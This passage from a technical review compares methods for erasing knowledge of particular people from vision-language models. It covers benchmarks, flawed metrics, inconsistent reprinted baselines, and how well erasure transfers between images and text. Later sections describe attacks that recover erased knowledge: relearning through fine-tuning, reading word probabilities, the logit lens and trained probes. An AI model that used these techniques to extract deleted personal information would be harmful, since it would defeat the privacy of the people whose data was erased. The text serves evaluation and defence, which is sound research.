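| Before erasure | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| LLMU | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to its original answers, and LLMU combines gradient ascent with similar replies. With 0.19 as the floor, DPO removed about 80% of what the model had learned about the forgotten authors, and LLMU removed about 60%. NPO went below the floor but also removed most of the knowledge the model was meant to retain, and gradient ascent destroyed both kinds of knowledge. But on forget quality, a separate measure on which the comparison model scores 1.00, DPO and LLMU score slightly below the unaltered model, so the two measures conflict on whether these methods made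 the model more like one that had never seen the authors.

### Scores below chance

Huo and colleagues write that a model should ideally treat a forgotten person's image as unknown and answer much as if it were guessing. They also write that it should minimise its probability of choosing the correct answer, which would lead to a score of 0%. These goals differ, because a model can avoid the right answer every time only if it still has the information to identify it. Anyone could then recover the person's profession by repeating the question with different options and noting which profession the model never chose.

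A score far below 25% can mean that the model has stopped giving valid answers, rather than that it is avoiding the right one. Scores for other people help to distinguish the two cases. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA's vision module without a mask or distillation, accuracy fell below 25% on images of everyone, which suggests general damage. MIP-Editor, the neuron-path method, left Qwen2.5-VL-3B at 4.8% on images of the targets and 58.2% on images of other people. Whether that model avoided the right option or chose none, it treated the targets differently from other people, so it must still have had some way of telling the two groups apart.

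Accuracy can fall even when the weights stay the same. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues added an instruction not to generate personal information. This lowered average accuracy on image and text questions about the targets from 51.7% to 46.8% in LLaVA and from 53.8% to 45.5% in Idefics2-8B. KL minimisation, which does change the weights, also left LLaVA at 46.8%. A drop of about five points therefore does not show that a model has lost the knowledge, because an instruction alone can cause it, and deleting the instruction would restore the original accuracy.

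### Word overlap and free answers

Free answers need a different measure, and the usual one is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the model's answer and the reference. Recall, *R*, is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision, *P*, is its length divided by the length of the answer. Huo and colleagues combine them as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Here is what the formula gives for two of their sample answers:

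| Reference | Model's answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anika Graves was born in 1985. | Anika Graves was born in 1992. | No | 0.83 |
| The individual in the image is an architect. | This person is an architect. | Yes | 0.46 |

The wrong answer scores far higher because it repeats the reference's wording. Papers also use the name ROUGE-L for different calculations. Liu et al. and Dontsov et al. describe a recall score, which doesn't penalise long answers. If a 60-word reply contains all six words of the reference in order, its recall is 1, but its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, is 0.18. Long replies could therefore explain why Qwen2-VL scored 0.116 on CLEAR's text questions before any erasure. Erasure by gradient difference raised that score to 0.125, an increase that *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* attributes to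 the known limitations of ROUGE-L.

Liu and colleagues warn that word overlap can create a false sense of privacy, and also ask GPT-4o to rate each answer's factual accuracy from 1 to 10. After MANU, their neuron-pruning method, LLaVA's ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap, fell by 24% on the targets, from 0.645 to 0.491. The factual rating fell from 6.78 to 3.27, which is 61% of the way to the minimum score of 1. Forgetting can therefore appear slight or substantial depending on the metric.

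The question format matters at least as much, because a model can evidently lose the ability to write a description and still choose many of the right answers from a list. In two of Huo and colleagues' examples from CLEAR, a model altered by gradient ascent describes a picture by repeating the word "thought", once for a forgotten author and once for a retained one. Yet on multiple-choice questions about images of the forgotten authors, accuracy after gradient ascent was still 57.4% in LLaVA and 55.3% in Qwen2-VL.

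### Facts that the model has only just learned

Invented people make the tests controllable, but they may also be unusually easy to erase. Huo and colleagues taught the models these people's profiles with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. Removing those matrices would return the model to its state before it learned about any of the 500 people. This shortcut doesn't exist for a celebrity the model learned about from many documents and pictures during its original training.

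Training also lasted only four passes through the data, and LLaVA's low values of *k* show that it learned little. Results from models that learned the profiles well, as on UMU-Bench, deserve more weight.

### Baseline scores that change between papers

Researchers judge a new method against published scores for older ones, so those scores should stay the same when a later paper reprints them. Wang and colleagues list results for the same five methods as Huo and colleagues, on the same two models and benchmarks. Of the 120 scores the two papers share, 110 are identical to the last digit. Fresh runs would have changed nearly all of them, so Wang and colleagues seem to have reprinted most of these scores.

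The other ten scores are all accuracies on images of retained or real-world subjects, and all ten are lower in the later paper. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, by most of the same researchers, differs from Huo and colleagues in 12 of the 120 scores, and again every one is lower. The table shows the largest differences for the retain sets, in accuracy on images of the invented people whom the model should still recognise:

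| Method, model and benchmark | Huo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMUnlearner, Qwen2-VL, MLLMU-Bench | 56.0% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Gradient difference, Qwen2-VL, CLEAR | 71.4% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Gradient ascent, LLaVA, CLEAR | 52.4% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| MMUnlearner, Qwen2-VL, CLEAR | 70.9% | 68.3% | 68.9% |

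Outside the retain sets, the largest difference is in MMUnlearner's score with Qwen2-VL on CLEAR's questions about real faces, which is 94.7% in the first two papers and 87.3% in the third.

The first row of the table affects the comparison most. Qwen2-VL scored 56.0% before erasure, and both later papers report that their own methods kept it there. That score ties with MMUnlearner's as Huo and colleagues reported it, but beats the reprinted figures by 3.4 points in one paper and 8.6 in the other. After correction for guessing, MMUnlearner removed 0%, 11% or 28% of the model's visual knowledge of other people, depending on which paper is right. Copying errors or partial reruns could explain the differences, but they consistently favor the newer methods, which makes small leads over the older ones hard to trust.

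### From image training to text answers

Erasure is of little use if it works only on the exact training examples, so MLLMU-Bench also tests it with altered portraits and reworded questions. In Liu and colleagues' results for LLaVA, gradient ascent lowered average accuracy on the targets by 7.3 points on the original questions and 9.5 on the altered ones. MANU lowered it by 10.5 and 6.2 points, respectively. The erasure therefore carried over to new pictures and wording, though not fully for MANU.

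It is less clear whether erasure carries over from pictures to names. Liu and colleagues report that erasing with image questions removes image answers but leaves much of the same knowledge available in text. Huo and colleagues, however, report that the same four plain methods, also trained only on image questions, remove textual knowledge more easily than visual knowledge.

Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench, but LLaVA had learned the targets better in Liu and colleagues' experiment, averaging 51.7% over image and text questions, compared with 42.1% in Huo and colleagues'. Their second models (Idefics2 and Qwen2-VL) and NPO settings also differed. Liu and colleagues scored free-form, fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice answers, whereas Huo and colleagues used only multiple choice on this benchmark.

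Results from more models and benchmarks fit Huo and colleagues' account better. The table gives the points lost on questions about the targets, first for image questions and then for text questions. The UMU-Bench results come from *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*.

| Benchmark and model | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | KL minimisation | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
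| MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA | 2.6 / 5.9 | 5.8 / 4.8 | 3.4 / 4.8 | 2.6 / 4.8 |
| MLLMU-Bench, Qwen2-VL | 4.8 / 8.3 | 0.8 / 2.2 | 9.6 / 9.7 | 5.6 / 4.6 |
| UMU-Bench, LLaVA | 22.3 / 24.0 | 22.0 / 22.0 | 26.0 / 26.0 | 22.0 / 23.0 |
| UMU-Bench, Qwen2-VL | 6.6 / 16.4 | 12.0 / 18.1 | 10.0 / 18.1 | 15.3 / 22.1 |

Text accuracy fell by at least as much as image accuracy in 14 of the 16 comparisons, although some of the differences are tiny. The conflict is also partly a matter of emphasis. After gradient ascent on UMU-Bench, LLaVA's accuracy on text questions about the targets had fallen by 24 points but was still 58%. The remaining accuracy matters more if the goal is to erase both kinds of knowledge, while the drop matters more if the goal is to preserve textual knowledge.

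A loss in text could come from general damage, so the scores for other people matter here too. On MLLMU-Bench, gradient ascent lowered LLaVA's scores on text questions almost as much for other people as for the targets. On UMU-Bench, by contrast, the four methods lowered text accuracy by 16 to 26 points on the targets and only 2 to 7 points on other people, in both models. This is good evidence that training on someone's portrait can damage the textual knowledge about that person in particular, as one would expect if image and text answers rely on the same stored facts, but only if the methods trained solely on image questions, as they did on the other benchmarks. The UMU-Bench paper describes the training data for the plain methods only as the forget set, and any text questions in it would explain the result without any transfer.

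### From text training to image answers

A developer could also erase knowledge using only text and hope that the model loses the image answers too. In Liu and colleagues' picture questions, text-only training lowered scores on free answers and missing words, which looks like erasure carrying over from text to images. But the missing-word questions always give the person's name, so a model can answer them without recognising the face. A lower score on these questions may mean only that the model has lost the facts linked to the name.

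Dontsov and colleagues tested erasing knowledge using text, images or both on CLEAR, and found that using both worked best. This suggests that erasure doesn't fully transfer from text to images or from images to text. But CLEAR requires both the biography and the face to be erased, so the result doesn't show how to remove only one of them.

Erasing unsafe behaviour seems to transfer from text to images more easily than erasing facts. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) asked whether text-only unlearning was enough to make vision-language models safe, and *Words Before Pixels* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites their study as evidence that the effects of such unlearning can carry over to requests with images. Dontsov and colleagues object that the study used safety-training datasets, which teach a model to suppress harmful replies and don't test whether it has lost particular knowledge.

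The objection is fair. A refusal can depend on components near the output that images and text both use, whereas forgetting a face requires changing how the model identifies the person from a picture. Nikankin and colleagues' image and text circuits also overlapped most at the last token, where a refusal would begin.

### Choosing text or images for each example

Yao and colleagues wrote each example in the forget set in three forms, with an image alone, with a text description in place of the image, and with the original image and question. They then applied an NPO-style method to different mixtures of these forms, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B. Their two datasets were VLGuard, which contains safe and unsafe requests about images, and a set of memes about COVID, which the models had to rate for harmfulness.

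Mixtures with plenty of text usually worked best. With 1,000 text examples and 500 image-and-text examples from VLGuard, the altered model met 97.5% of unsafe requests with a refusal or an irrelevant answer, but it also handled safe requests less well. A mixture of 500 examples of each kind preserved more of the model's usefulness but suppressed unsafe answers much less. Training on text alone could weaken the model's ability to use what an image shows. Training set size accounts for some of these differences, because the strongest erasures came from the larger mixtures.

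Their method, ModRoute, uses gradients to find examples that would put the most pressure on the visual part of the model, and it converts those to text. This is how it compared with simpler choices for LLaVA on VLGuard, using a score that combines erasure with usefulness:

| Training examples | Combined score |
|---|---|
| All with image and text | 0.524 |
| All as text | 0.575 |
| Best random mixture | 0.826 |
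| ModRoute | 0.847 |

Most of the improvement came from mixing the two formats, since choosing the examples at random did nearly as well. The forgetting score also counts an irrelevant reply as a success, so a high score could mean either that the model is safer or that it has become worse at understanding requests.

This approach would be hard to use on a face. A written description of an unsafe picture can contain everything that makes the request harmful, but "a woman with brown hair" doesn't identify Clara. Adding her name would identify her, but the training would then act on her textual knowledge, which a visual erasure is supposed to keep.

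### Relearning from a few examples

A model that scores low on the erased knowledge may have lost it or may merely no longer use it. Researchers can test this with a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the altered model on a few of the forgotten examples. If knowledge about the remaining examples returns quickly, the erasure probably hid that knowledge rather than removing it.

In December 2025, Wang and colleagues published what they describe as the first such test for vision-language models. They compared MMUnlearner, MANU and their own method, Visual Knowledge Distillation, which changes only the vision module. They fine-tuned each altered model, apparently LLaVA, on 20% of the forgotten image data for five epochs. The last two columns give the gains on the targets in percentage points:

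| Method | Image accuracy before | Image accuracy after | Gain, image | Gain, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMUnlearner | 29.1% | 37.4% | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| MANU | 38.6% | 42.9% | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Visual Knowledge Distillation | 29.3% | 30.6% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Relearning raised accuracy less for MANU than for MMUnlearner, partly because MANU had erased less. If the original image accuracy was 45.8%, as in the main experiment, relearning restored about 60% of what MANU had removed, 50% for MMUnlearner and 8% for Visual Knowledge Distillation. By that measure, MANU's erasure was the least durable of the three.

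But the starting scores in the relearning test don't match the main experiment. Text accuracy on the targets starts at 43.6% for MMUnlearner and 43.2% for Visual Knowledge Distillation, although LLaVA scored only 38.4% in the main results before any erasure. The relearning test must have used a different model or different questions, so the recovered shares are only estimates.

The attack may also have been too weak. If the test questions included the 20% that the attacker used for training, restoring only those to their original accuracy would have raised the score for Visual Knowledge Distillation by about 3.3 points, but the score rose by 1.3. Accuracy also varied between 27.6% and 30.6% during the attack, so the final gain is no larger than the fluctuations. The model seems to have learned little even from the examples it was shown, so we can't tell from this result how much a longer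 attack or a higher learning rate would recover.

Pruning could contribute to this resistance. A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero produces no output and receives no gradient, so ordinary fine-tuning can't restore it. Relearning would then have to form new connections through other neurons, even if the rest of the model still held the facts. MANU and Visual Knowledge Distillation prune neurons, while MMUnlearner leaves every weight trainable.

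The test also lacks a comparison with a model that never learned about the targets. Such a model would improve somewhat too, because the training examples teach it the style of the questions. Only gains beyond that would show that old knowledge had returned.

Relearning with images raised MMUnlearner's text accuracy by 9.8 points, more than it raised image accuracy. Training on images may have reactivated facts that both kinds of question use, or the model may have just got better at multiple-choice questions about these profiles.

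If the original model was openly released, anyone who kept a copy can undo a vision-only erasure by reattaching the old vision module, without retraining the model. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore matters mainly when the company keeps the original private.

### Further deletion requests

Companies would receive deletion requests over time, and a later erasure could undo an earlier one. To test this, *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* splits MLLMU-Bench's forget set into five groups and erases them one after another. Later erasures only mildly affected how well the models had forgotten earlier groups.

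The damage to other knowledge accumulated faster. With MANU, image accuracy on other invented people dropped sharply from the second erasure onwards, and accuracy on celebrities from the fifth. With MMUnlearner, accuracy on celebrities fell from the second erasure and accuracy on other invented people from the fifth. Both declined more slowly with the paper's own method. A method that looks selective after one erasure request may therefore not remain selective after many.

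### Reading what the model doesn't write

An attacker who can inspect the model can look beyond its answers, most simply at its word probabilities. Dontsov and colleagues use these for one of CLEAR's measures. They divide the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed answers, after adjusting for length. Suppose a model nearly always replies "I don't know" about Clara's profession, but gives "software engineer" a probability of 0.4% and three wrong professions 0.1% each. The correct answer then gets 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%, of the total, so it is still the most probable of the four professions even though the written reply doesn't reveal it.

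UnLOK-VQA, a benchmark by Patil and colleagues, tests methods for deleting knowledge from vision-language models by trying to extract the deleted knowledge. Some of the attacks read the model's intermediate layers, and the logit lens is one way to read them. If "engineer" ranks highly in a middle layer when the model is given Clara's portrait, the model can probably still link her face to her profession, even if later layers suppress the answer.

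A trained probe needs more care because, given labelled portraits of Clara and other people, it may learn to recognise her from ordinary facial features that any good vision encoder represents. It would then succeed even on a model that had never learned who she was. To show that an erasure left something behind, the same kind of probe has to do better on the altered model than on a model trained without data about her.
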